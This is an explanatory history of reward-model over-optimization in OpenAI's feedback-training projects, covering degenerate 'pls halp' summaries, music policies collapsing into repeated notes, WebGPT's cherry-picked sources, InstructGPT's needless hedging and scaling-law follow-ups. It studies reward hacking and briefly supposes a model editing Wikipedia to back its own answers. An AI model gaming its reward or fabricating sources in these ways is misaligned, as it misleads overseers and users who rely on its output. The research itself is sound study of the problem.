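Whether the correction is fair depends on why labelers liked longer summaries. A summary that uses the extra words to make another important point is more informative, and correcting for length removes that benefit along with any advantage gained from padding. The researchers treat the right length as an arbitrary choice between brevity and coverage, so they report both figures.

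The length correction is much less reliable for news. OpenAI writes that the feedback model's summaries are rated higher than the references after controlling for length. But the model's news summaries averaged 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30, while the references averaged 314, so the claim requires extending a trend to summaries almost twice as long as the model usually wrote. In the paper, OpenAI is more careful and says the model's summaries and the references are difficult to compare directly.

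When labelers compared two summaries from the larger supervised model, they picked the longer one only 57% of the time. Yet the policies' summaries grew almost to the 48-token limit, much as the 2019 summarizers had turned occasional copying into constant copying. The KL coefficient β was 0.05 in the main runs, so at the optimum a score advantage of 0.1 points would multiply the odds of a longer summary by about seven. The reward model also favored length somewhat more than people did, but the token limit kept the summaries from growing further.

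## 2020: degenerate summaries under heavy optimization

The copying summarizers and the explicit model of 2019 surprised OpenAI, but it caused the failure in its second project on purpose. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far they could train a policy against a reward model before the model's scores became useless, so they overtrained some policies and asked labelers to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, and the most extreme policy wrote much the same misspelled complaint for every post shown in the paper. This is *over-optimization*, in which training pushes a policy so far towards a high score that its real quality falls while the score still rises.

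### Weakening the penalty

The experiment used one of the project's earlier reward models, rm3, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, almost three quarters of the final dataset. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against it with PPO, lowering the coefficient β to weaken the KL penalty. They list three in an appendix and mention a fourth, far more extreme one in a caption.

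| KL coefficient β | KL divergence from the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |
| Not published | 250 nats |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL divergence by five, which is close to what the formula for the optimal policy implies. If the scores of the baseline's summaries follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, weighting each summary by exp(r/β) raises the average score by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so halving β should quadruple the divergence. If the same rule held at much lower values of β, reaching 250 nats would take a β of about 0.014. But the most extreme policy may have had no penalty at all, which is how nostalgebraist describes it in the post *On learning to summarize*.

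A policy could reach 250 nats by writing only a kind of text that the supervised baseline would produce about once in 10¹⁰⁸ summaries. Spread over the 48 tokens of the longest allowed summary, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under this policy as under the baseline.

### The score rose while the summaries got worse

Stiennon and colleagues plot two lines against the degree of optimization, one for how often labelers actually preferred a policy's summaries to the reference summaries and one for how often the reward model predicted they would. The prediction comes from the difference between the two summaries' scores, which the researchers shifted so that the reference summaries averaged zero. A summary scoring 1 should beat a reference scoring 0 in 73% of comparisons, and a summary scoring 4 should win 98% of the time.

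Both lines rise at first, so the early gains were real. Then the labelers' preference levels off and falls, while the predicted preference keeps climbing. By the end, the two are anti-correlated, so labelers tended to like higher-scoring policies less.

The average reward model score rose steadily throughout, and only labelers' comparisons revealed that the summaries had started to get worse. The KL divergence gives some warning, but it doesn't show at what point further optimization against a particular reward model becomes harmful.

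*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, OpenAI's blog post on the project, adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. The reward model's training data included many reference summaries, so its scores apparently stayed useful up to about the highest level reached by human-written text. The model had few training examples of any kind above that level.

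The experiment covered one reward model, one task and a small number of policies. Another reward model trained on the same labels might have failed earlier or later. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer both affected a reward model's accuracy, so they normally trained 3 to 10 versions and kept the best. They did not publish the same curve for their final reward models. The evidence that a turning point exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for where it lies. The researchers also cited a robotics project in which learned rewards behaved similarly, which makes it less likely that the decline was peculiar to summaries.

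The project trained its two main policies against the final reward models. The smaller one moved 18 nats and the larger one 14, both far below 250. Labelers preferred both policies' summaries to the references, so neither policy had gone badly past its turning point, although a different β might have produced even better summaries.

### "Pls halp"

OpenAI's blog post shows three policies' summaries of a Reddit post in which a 28-year-old snowboarder from San Jose asks if he is too old to take up gymnastics. In the supervised baseline's summary, he asks whether it is too late to become a "gymnaste". The optimized policy's summary is more fluent, though he oddly asks if it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". The over-optimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", then describes the harm this does to his fitness and studies, and ends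 with a wish to change "this dumbass" policy.

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries by this policy. They follow one template so closely that it is possible to count the parts.

| Feature | Summaries that have it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| A string of three question marks | 8 |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| "thoght wise" or a variant of it | 8 |
| "dumbass" | 8 |
| "pls" at or near the end | 8 |
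| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| "compromise" | 6 |
| "pls halp" as the last two words | 5 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

The researchers say the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, and the topic is usually still clear. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy writes that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", which is recognizable and roughly correct.

The details are less reliable, because many of them come from the template. In one reference summary, a person had lost a job almost a year earlier and was struggling with debt and motivation. The policy's summary describes a "kid" who puts off looking for work for medical reasons. Another reference describes a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day. The policy's version describes an employee who refuses to be replaced and does not mention Netflix, so it barely conveys even the rough gist.

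Still, these summaries depend on the posts, unlike the strings of repeated words that OpenAI's unpenalized policy produced in 2019. The 2020 reward model took both the post and the summary as input, and tests of the final versions suggest that it was very good at detecting when the two were unrelated. An unrelated summary would probably have scored lower, which may be why the summaries stayed on topic even though they became ungrammatical and inaccurate.

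### Why nonsense earned a high score

Stiennon and colleagues explain that a reward model has limited capacity and learns from a small number of comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of summaries. According to their appendix, only 2,599 of the 47,145 comparisons used to train rm3 included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its baseline. The most heavily selected summaries in that data were the best of 63 samples, which corresponds to a divergence of 3.2 nats.

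Nothing in this data resembled the output of a policy at 250 nats. The reward model was trained only on pairs that labelers compared, so its score for a text full of "postponees" depended on how it happened to generalize. It will score some unfamiliar texts too low, which does little harm because training makes those texts less common. When it scores a text too high, PPO makes that text more common, and the policy then produces variations on it, some of which score higher still.

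The KL penalty normally keeps such texts rare. At β = 0.05, a kind of text that the baseline produces once in 10¹⁰⁸ summaries becomes as common as ordinary summaries if it has an advantage of about 12.5 points. This is because exp(12.5/0.05) is e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸. At β = 0.014, an advantage of 3.5 points is enough, and with no penalty, any advantage is enough.

Random errors in the scores would not produce the whole curve. Suppose that a summary's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. A summary that scores four points above average would then be, on average, two points better than average, so quality would still rise with the score. This would explain why the two lines separate but not why labelers' preference fell. For quality to fall, training must reach texts where the reward model's errors are much larger than usual,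 or where the policy raises the score through changes that also lower quality.

The template may explain some of those undeserved points. It reads like a caricature of a good summary of a relationship problem, with a person who behaves badly, an attempt at compromise, a list of consequences and a plea for help. Most of the posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice. A reward model could have learned to score each element highly without learning that it must also be true. The researchers do not propose this explanation, and it doesn't account for the misspellings.

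In a comment under *On learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist connected the samples with the "bizarre behavior" that the 2017 paper had reported when the reward network got no new labels during training. The Pong agent's endless volleys were one example. The conditions were similar in 2020, since the reward model stayed fixed while each policy trained.

However, OpenAI did collect new labels between runs. It trained the final reward models on another 17,687 comparisons, 12,081 of which included a summary from one of the three moderately optimized policies in the table of β values. The 250-nat policy does not appear in the list of training data, so the final reward models were never trained on labels for its summaries. They may also have misjudged summaries at that distance.

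Even at ordinary distances, the final reward models agreed with labelers less often when judging summaries from a trained policy. For pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the smaller reward model agreed with labelers 67.5% of the time and the larger one 69.7%. For pairs from the feedback-trained model of the same size, agreement fell to 57.4% and 62.3%. Some of this drop probably occurred because the pairs were harder to judge, since labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to about 60%. The 60% figure has a margin of error of six points.

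### Tests with known answers

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was supposed to be better. The table shows how often each model scored that summary higher.

| Summary that should win | Alternative | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's title | A random title from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
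| The first three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| The reference summary | The reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| The reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The models were good at checking who did what to whom, and at matching a summary to its post. They could also respond to small changes in meaning. When a labeler improved one summary by changing "a guy" to "my ex", its score rose by 0.69, which doubled its predicted odds of being preferred to any given alternative.

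But some crude tricks worked. The test with the added question used only posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. In about two thirds of cases, the smaller model still scored the version with the question higher. The larger model did much better on this test but worse on the repeated title, which it scored above the single title in more than 40% of cases. So the larger reward model, though more accurate overall, was not safer in every respect.

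The researchers also asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then had other people and the reward models compare the edited summaries with the originals. The paper's appendix and main text give slightly different results for this test, and the figures here come from the appendix.

| Edits that made the summary | People preferred the edit | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
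| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

When an edit improved a summary by making it longer, the reward models preferred the edited version about as often as people did. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the models preferred it less often than people did, by 10 percentage points or more. For these shortening edits, the main text reports 62.6% for the larger model and 76.4% for people, which makes the bias look slightly worse. The overall averages imply that about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer, so people mostly improved summaries by adding something. A reward model trained on such preferences can easily learn to overvalue length itself.

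These results may explain why the degenerate summaries are long and end by begging for help, but both links are inferences. The smaller reward model's bias toward "What should I do?" would fit the phrase "pls halp", and a bias toward length would reward a template that adds the same clauses to every summary. However, the researchers ran the tests on their final reward models, while the degenerate policy was trained against the earlier rm3, and they did not measure how much each phrase contributed to the policy's score.

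More labels of the same kind would probably have fixed such weaknesses slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. Those figures also describe accuracy on ordinary summaries, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on text that only a heavily optimized policy would write.

### Picking the best of N

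*Best-of-N* sampling is another way, besides PPO, to optimize against a reward model. It has a model write N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. Stiennon and colleagues tested it with N up to 2,048, using samples from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline.

The KL divergence of best-of-N has an exact formula. Rank everything the baseline might write by its score, and let u be the fraction of its output that scores lower than a given summary. For ordinary samples, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its probability density is N·u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. This density is also the ratio of the best-of-N policy's probabilities to the baseline's, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log N + (N − 1)·log u. For the best of N samples, log u averages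 −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 64, log N is 4.16 and (N − 1)/N is 0.98, so the divergence is about 3.2 nats. The formula assumes that samples rarely tie.

| N | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 nats |
| 64 | 3.2 nats |
| 512 | 5.2 nats |
| 2,048 | 6.6 nats |

Best-of-N needs about 2.7 times as many samples for each additional nat, so matching the 19 nats of the PPO policy with β = 0.05 would take almost 500 million samples per summary.

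Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO policies earned the same average reward, labelers considered their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies had moved further from the baseline. PPO apparently makes changes that increase this divergence without raising the reward. The same divergence in nats therefore reflects different amounts of optimization under the two methods, and a safe limit for one may not suit the other.

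Best-of-N also exploits a reward model's errors less than PPO does. It can only choose among texts that the baseline writes, and even 2,048 attempts would almost certainly include none of the degenerate summaries. Because it uses only the ranking, an overrated text that wins by 10 points has no more influence than one that wins by 0.1, whereas under PPO the effect of the margin is exponential. A reward model could therefore pass a best-of-N test and still fail badly when a policy is trained against it.

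### ROUGE was easier to over-optimize

The researchers used best-of-N sampling to compare their reward models with ROUGE, a word-overlap score. They sampled N summaries of each post and kept the one that ROUGE or a reward model scored highest. Labelers then judged the chosen summaries at different values of N.

As N increased, selecting by ROUGE first improved the summaries and then made them worse. Preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, than with any of the reward models. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of comparing each sample with a human-written summary of the same post, while the reward models were given only the post and the sample.

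One reason is that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was only weakly related to labelers' preferences. ROUGE scores matched their choices about 57% of the time for pairs of summaries from the supervised models, and 50% of the time, which is chance level, for pairs from the feedback-trained model.

As Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers had already found that optimizing ROUGE does not reliably improve summaries. The comparison still helps show how serious the degenerate summaries were. A learned reward model could fail badly, but it was a better target than ROUGE, the automatic score most of the field was using, and could be optimized further before it failed.

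### An outsider's attempt with folk tunes

Before OpenAI published the 2020 results, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen ran into similar trouble with the code from the first project. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes experiments from November 2019 to January 2020 with one of the smallest versions of GPT-2. The model wrote tunes in ABC notation, a text format in which letters stand for notes. Branwen listened to pairs of tunes for about 10 seconds each and picked the better one. After each round of training, Branwen rated tunes from the new policy.

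Training failed at first because the code still applied a rule from OpenAI's fiction tasks that gave −1 to text without a well-placed period. Most ABC tunes contain no periods, so every sample got the same score and the policy could not learn. Branwen found the rule by rereading the paper and removed it.

Branwen also loosened the KL penalty, which seemed to keep the policy from trying anything new, by lowering the starting coefficient from 0.15 to 0.02 and raising the target divergence from 6 nats to 25. The policy then repeatedly collapsed into playing one or two notes endlessly. After Branwen restored a strong penalty, the policy still collapsed, but it stayed steady for a long time and then failed all at once instead of getting worse gradually.

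New labels did not solve the problem either. Over about 23 rounds of training and rating, Branwen rated 7,429 pairs by hand (counting ties twice) and listened for more than 40 hours. To save time, the rating script automatically marked a tune as the loser if it contained any of a long list of repetitive patterns from earlier collapses. In a later comment under *On learning to summarize*, Branwen recalled that the policy would just find slightly different examples. The reward model seemed to learn that particular repetitive patterns were bad, but not that repetition in general was.

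For a final test, Branwen stopped a run shortly before the expected collapse and compared its tunes with the original model's, without knowing which was which. The trained policy won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, though Branwen's page mistakenly gives 46%. With so few comparisons, the result could be due to chance, but it doesn't show an improvement.

These experiments are independent evidence that a policy can exploit a weak reward model even with a KL penalty and repeated relabeling. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI's own system. Branwen had two consumer graphics cards and trained the policy on batches of 18 samples instead of 512. Such small batches can make PPO unstable regardless of the reward model, and that instability can produce the same string of notes as an exploited reward model. Language models of that period also tended to repeat themselves without any reinforcement learning.

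Branwen mainly blamed the reward model, which had too few ratings to learn from. OpenAI's labelers had usually compared different continuations of the same passage, so each choice isolated a fairly small difference. Branwen's pairs were unrelated tunes that could differ in every way, so a single choice between them conveyed much less. The automatic ratings may have made this worse. They outnumbered the manual ratings by more than two to one, so the reward model may have learned mostly to recognize broken notation instead of good music.

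When the 2020 paper appeared, Branwen took OpenAI's success as support for this view, because larger models learn more from each label. OpenAI gave more credit to careful labeling, but Branwen doubted that label quality was the problem with the music, since nobody could be a better judge of Branwen's taste.

Branwen also proposed dropping the policy and using the reward model's gradients to adjust a text directly to maximize its score. This would avoid PPO's instability, but it would also search more directly for texts that the reward model scores too highly. It would therefore need a much more robust reward model than the one that kept rewarding repeated notes.

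## 2021 to early 2022: which lessons reached the next projects

Ziegler and colleagues closed their 2019 paper with four lessons: collect labels in batches, keep the reward model and the policy as separate networks, give labelers less ambiguous tasks, and let labelers stop a run that has gone wrong. The 2020 over-optimization experiment showed that a policy can train against a reward model only so far before the real quality of its output falls. Jeffrey Wu co-wrote both early papers and the company's next papers on book summarization, web browsing, instruction following and critiques, so OpenAI was well placed to apply these lessons. The later projects adopted most of them, but none of their papers describes a way for labelers to stop a run, and training still rewarded unintended habits.

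### Books, a browser and instructions

The next three feedback projects used GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in versions of up to 175 billion parameters. Each started from a model trained on human-written examples and collected its comparisons between training runs rather than during them.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize whole novels. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book, so the researchers divided the task into steps. The model summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Labelers judged each summary against the passage or summaries it was based on.

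In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the InstructGPT models to write stories, brainstorm, answer questions and carry out other requests from OpenAI's customers.

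| | Books | WebGPT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | Many from the 2020 project | 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
| Selection and checks | Long training, feedback from a second labeler | Paid trial of a few hours, checked by hand | Screening test on sensitive content and agreement with researchers |
| Agreement between labelers | Nearly 80% | 73% | 73% |
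| KL coefficient β | 0.02 in most runs | 0.02 | Not given in the main text |
| Reported or suspected exploit | A stock opening phrase | Cherry-picked sources | Needless hedging |

### Separate networks

In 2019, the researchers had tried several times to train the reward model and the policy as one network with two outputs. They hoped the policy's training would also strengthen the reward model, so that the policy could not exploit it. But they had at most 60,000 labels for training the reward model, compared with two million generated texts for training the policy. Keeping the network good at both tasks seemed to require many passes over the labels, which made it overfit.

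The later projects kept the policy and the reward model separate. They did reuse the reward model in a limited way, through PPO's *value function*, which predicts the final score of an unfinished text. Wu and colleagues started the value function as a copy of the reward model and found that this helped learning. Ouyang and colleagues also started with a copy. Because the copying happens only once, later training of the policy cannot alter the reward model.

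When the reward model and policy are separate networks, they can also differ in size. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for its 175-billion-parameter policy because this saved computation and the largest reward models could be unstable to train. A policy 29 times the size of its reward model might be better at finding that model's mistakes, but the paper's main text includes no test of this.

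Overfitting recurred in a different form with InstructGPT. Its labelers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each output appeared several times, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

### Less ambiguous tasks

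WebGPT went furthest in making the labelers' task clearer. Labelers judged whether a reliable quoted source or common knowledge supported an answer's claims, and didn't have to research whether the answer was true. In the full procedure, they rated the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on specific qualities before choosing a winner. Each comparison took about 10 minutes, so the 21,548 that Nakano and colleagues collected took roughly 3,600 hours.

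The reward model used little of this detail, training only on whether one answer was better, worse or equally good overall. The researchers also trained it to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, labelers could also skip the detailed steps in 90% of comparisons. The steps may still have improved the labels by making people read carefully, but labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time, about the same as for Reddit summaries in 2020.

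The book project addressed a narrower problem, the preference for longer summaries seen in 2020. Wu and colleagues told labelers to treat a summary's length as its budget and judge how well the summary used it, so a 100-token summary did not have to cover as much as a 200-token one. The researchers found that length then had an insignificant effect on quality, and the models did not often reach the length limits. Of all the changes in these projects, this one most plausibly removed a known exploit.

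InstructGPT's task, by contrast, was broader and harder to define. Labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, and the criteria could conflict when someone asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from a standard that the researchers knew differed from their own. They explain that training a model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

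### Shortcuts and fresh judges

The 2019 researchers had inferred from their results that labelers were taking a shortcut. Nakano and colleagues used a survey question to ask their contractors directly whether they had found any shortcuts for doing the task more quickly, and what those were. The paper reports the survey's numerical ratings but not the answers to this question, so it is unclear what the researchers learned.

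Two of the projects also addressed the risk of having the same people train and evaluate a model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data. These labelers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labelers did. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%.

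For one of WebGPT's tests, OpenAI removed the citations from the answers and hired contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Neither model's success can therefore have depended entirely on a few people's quirks. But these tests would not detect a habit that most paid labelers share, and InstructGPT's second group of labelers came from the same companies as the first.

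### How far to optimize

The book project and WebGPT both used β = 0.02, down from 0.05 in the main runs of 2020. The later penalty was weaker, since the reward models in all of these projects express scores as log odds, which makes the coefficients comparable. At the optimum, a score advantage of 0.1 points multiplied a text's odds by about 150, compared with about 7 in 2020.

WebGPT made up for this by stopping training early, after 18 to 30 rounds of PPO, when the policies had moved between 6.8 and about 12 nats from their starting points. For the largest model, the researchers compared a couple of KL limits using human evaluations, then used the results to set limits for the smaller models. This was a sensible response to the 2020 over-optimization experiment.

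Wu and colleagues say they chose β in an ad hoc way to reach a divergence that seemed reasonable, but they do not give its value. Their runs were also shorter, with at most 200,000 episodes compared with two million in 2019.

InstructGPT combined the KL penalty with a second restraint. Feedback training had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers therefore continued to train it on ordinary text at the same time, maximizing

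E( r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ) + γ · E( log π(z) )

The first average is the usual reward, with the supervised model as ρ. In the second, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets the weight on keeping the policy able to predict such passages.

This worked better than raising β. A larger β reduced the reward significantly, and performance on two reading comprehension tests never fully recovered. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results. Evidently, a strong KL penalty can keep the policy's outputs close to the starting model's without preserving all of that model's abilities.

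### WebGPT's comparison of PPO and best-of-N

WebGPT offers the most direct comparison of two ways to use a reward model. Nakano and colleagues started with a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate people. In one version, they trained it further with PPO. In the other, they had it answer each question 64 times and kept the answer the reward model scored highest.

| Method | Preferred to the imitation model | Gain in log odds | KL divergence |
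|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 0.32 | About 12 nats |
| Best of 64 | 68% | 0.75 | 3.2 nats |

The 3.2 nats for best-of-64 come from the exact formula for best-of-N sampling. PPO moved the model almost four times as far but produced less than half the gain. Using both was little better than best-of-64 alone, and the researchers left PPO out of the models behind their main results.

Over-optimization may be one reason PPO did worse than best-of-64. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and by best-of-N, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. The researchers also note that PPO needs careful tuning, and that best-of-64 gets 64 attempts at every question and can choose among them after seeing what each search found, which helps when search results are unpredictable. The comparison can't separate these causes, and PPO remains attractive when generating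 64 answers would take too much computation.

A stronger hint comes from a second reward model, which the researchers trained on different comparisons to check the first. If the first model chooses an answer because of an error in its own training data, the second is less likely to make the same mistake. To estimate the quality of best-of-n cheaply, they generated N answers, sorted them by the first model's score, and calculated

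Σ (from i = n to N) of [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] · R_val(S_i)

Here S_i is the answer with the i-th lowest score, R_val is the second model's score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that S_i is the best of n answers picked at random from the N. With four answers and n = 2, the top answer has a weight of 3/6, the next 2/6, the third 1/6 and the lowest zero.

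This estimate predicted people's preferences well up to n = 64, so there was no sign of serious over-optimization by best-of-n in that range. The researchers found the second model reliable only for policies that had not been trained with PPO, which suggests that PPO training led policies to exploit errors the two models shared. They give no figures for how unreliable the second model was on PPO-trained policies. They also expected the estimate to become too optimistic at large enough n, even without PPO.

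They also warned about baselines. PPO had at first seemed much better than imitation, but much of its advantage disappeared once they tuned the imitation model properly. The book project had run a fairer test of whether feedback is worth collecting, which the 2020 project had considered too expensive. Wu and colleagues used the same labelers for both kinds of data and compared 6-billion-parameter models on short passages. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as training on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the feedback model clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though its data took less labeler time (about 1.8 minutes per comparison and 6.5 per summary).

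### Habits that training still rewarded

At one point, the book model strongly favored summaries that began with a character's name followed by "reflects". The researchers had considered starting each new policy from the previous feedback-trained one, but reinforcement learning seemed to reduce variety in harmful ways. They instead always started from the latest supervised model and measured the KL penalty from that model too, which kept habits from passing directly from one policy to the next. The paper doesn't report how common the phrase was or whether labelers liked it.

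The concern with WebGPT was that the model chose its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for quoting sources that labelers will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence overall. This weakness resembles the one behind the 2017 robot hand, because in both cases the evaluators could judge only what the system showed them.

The researchers saw "early signs" of cherry-picking in the models' tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They tested this tendency with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, worded skeptically, neutrally or as if the belief were true. Questions that assumed the belief seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models also rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. This is weak evidence of cherry-picking,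 especially since the models could have learned from GPT-3 to accept a question's assumptions.

InstructGPT's hedging is closer to the copying of 2019. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. They suspect that the labelers began to favor hedging in general and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, a reasonable instruction again led a model to exaggerate the behavior it was meant to encourage. Ouyang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem and do not report how often it occurred.

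The paper's acknowledgments also mention that two outside researchers pointed out that an automatic measure of truthfulness overstated the improvement in OpenAI's PPO models. This was not reward hacking, because the models had not been trained on that measure, but it shows why the researchers could not assume that an automatic score would stay reliable after training changed a model's style.

### From choosing summaries to criticizing them

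In an early attempt at an idea Ziegler and colleagues had proposed, the book project had people point out a summary's flaws instead of choosing between summaries. Labelers highlighted passages with errors of coverage, coherence or accuracy. Training a model on these highlights before training it as a reward model did not make it a better one, though the researchers called the attempt very exploratory. Ouyang and colleagues also proposed corrections and written critiques as alternatives to comparisons, but did not test them.

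OpenAI turned seriously to critiques in June 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models both to summarize particular aspects of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story about "King Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it should mention Minecraft, the video game in which the story is set.

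Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. When another labeler had hidden a flaw in the summary, labelers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques also made labelers stricter. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

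The design could have created a new shortcut, because labelers could adopt a model's critique with one click and edited only 15.3% of those they used. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the critiques. These writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73% when labelers did not, so the extra critiques did not come mostly from careless clicking.

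Those figures are less encouraging for the 2019 idea. Even without a model's help, the judges rejected more than a quarter of the flaws that labelers reported, so people often disagreed about whether a flaw was real, not just about which was worst. But the judges had written the summaries themselves and may have been reluctant to accept flaws they hadn't intended.

The project also did not use critiques to train a better policy. The researchers first tried a task based on comparing answers, the kind of data a reward model needs, but found it harder to work with. They trained all their models by imitation and did not know whether the benefits would persist under reinforcement learning. Their measurements suggested that a model could sometimes recognize a poor answer without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

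### Stopping a bad run

None of these four papers describes a mechanism like the Andon cord. OpenAI may have built one without publishing it. The book and InstructGPT projects gave labelers a shared chat for reporting problems, but labelers saw outputs only between runs.

The book project also had a bad run, in which its last 175-billion-parameter model came out noticeably worse than the one before. Labelers rated it lower at every level, from single passages upward. The supervised model and the reward model had not become significantly worse on the lower-level tests, so the researchers suspected the reinforcement learning stage, but they could not rule out a bug or ordinary variation between runs. Human ratings had already shown the decline before the final evaluation, and the researchers used the earlier model for their remaining results. An emergency stop might not have helped much, since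 the summaries were only worse on average and no single one would have looked alarming.

Other errors were even harder to see from the output. For part of the book project, labelers compared two summaries that followed the same earlier text, but the reward model received different earlier text for each summary. In WebGPT, a bug made PPO train the two smaller policies against the reward model's latest weights instead of the intended smoothed average.

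Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model happened to try it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because its browser could only run searches and follow links. For more capable models, they suggested tripwire tests to detect such behavior early, but they did not describe building any.

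## 2022 to 2026: later tests of the early findings

OpenAI's 2020 over-optimization experiment covered only one reward model and a few policies, because every point on the curve needed new comparisons from labelers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Other researchers tested what happens when human evaluators reward the wrong thing, and OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT in 2025.

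### Measuring the fall without labelers

Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any number of answers cheaply, they could track true quality, as the experiment defined it, at every stage.

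The gold score rose and then fell, much as labelers' preference had in 2020. Two formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The number a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method.

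With best-of-N, quality peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The best-of-N formula, chosen using values of N up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

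Larger proxies had a smaller b, so policies could train against them longer before quality fell. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps.

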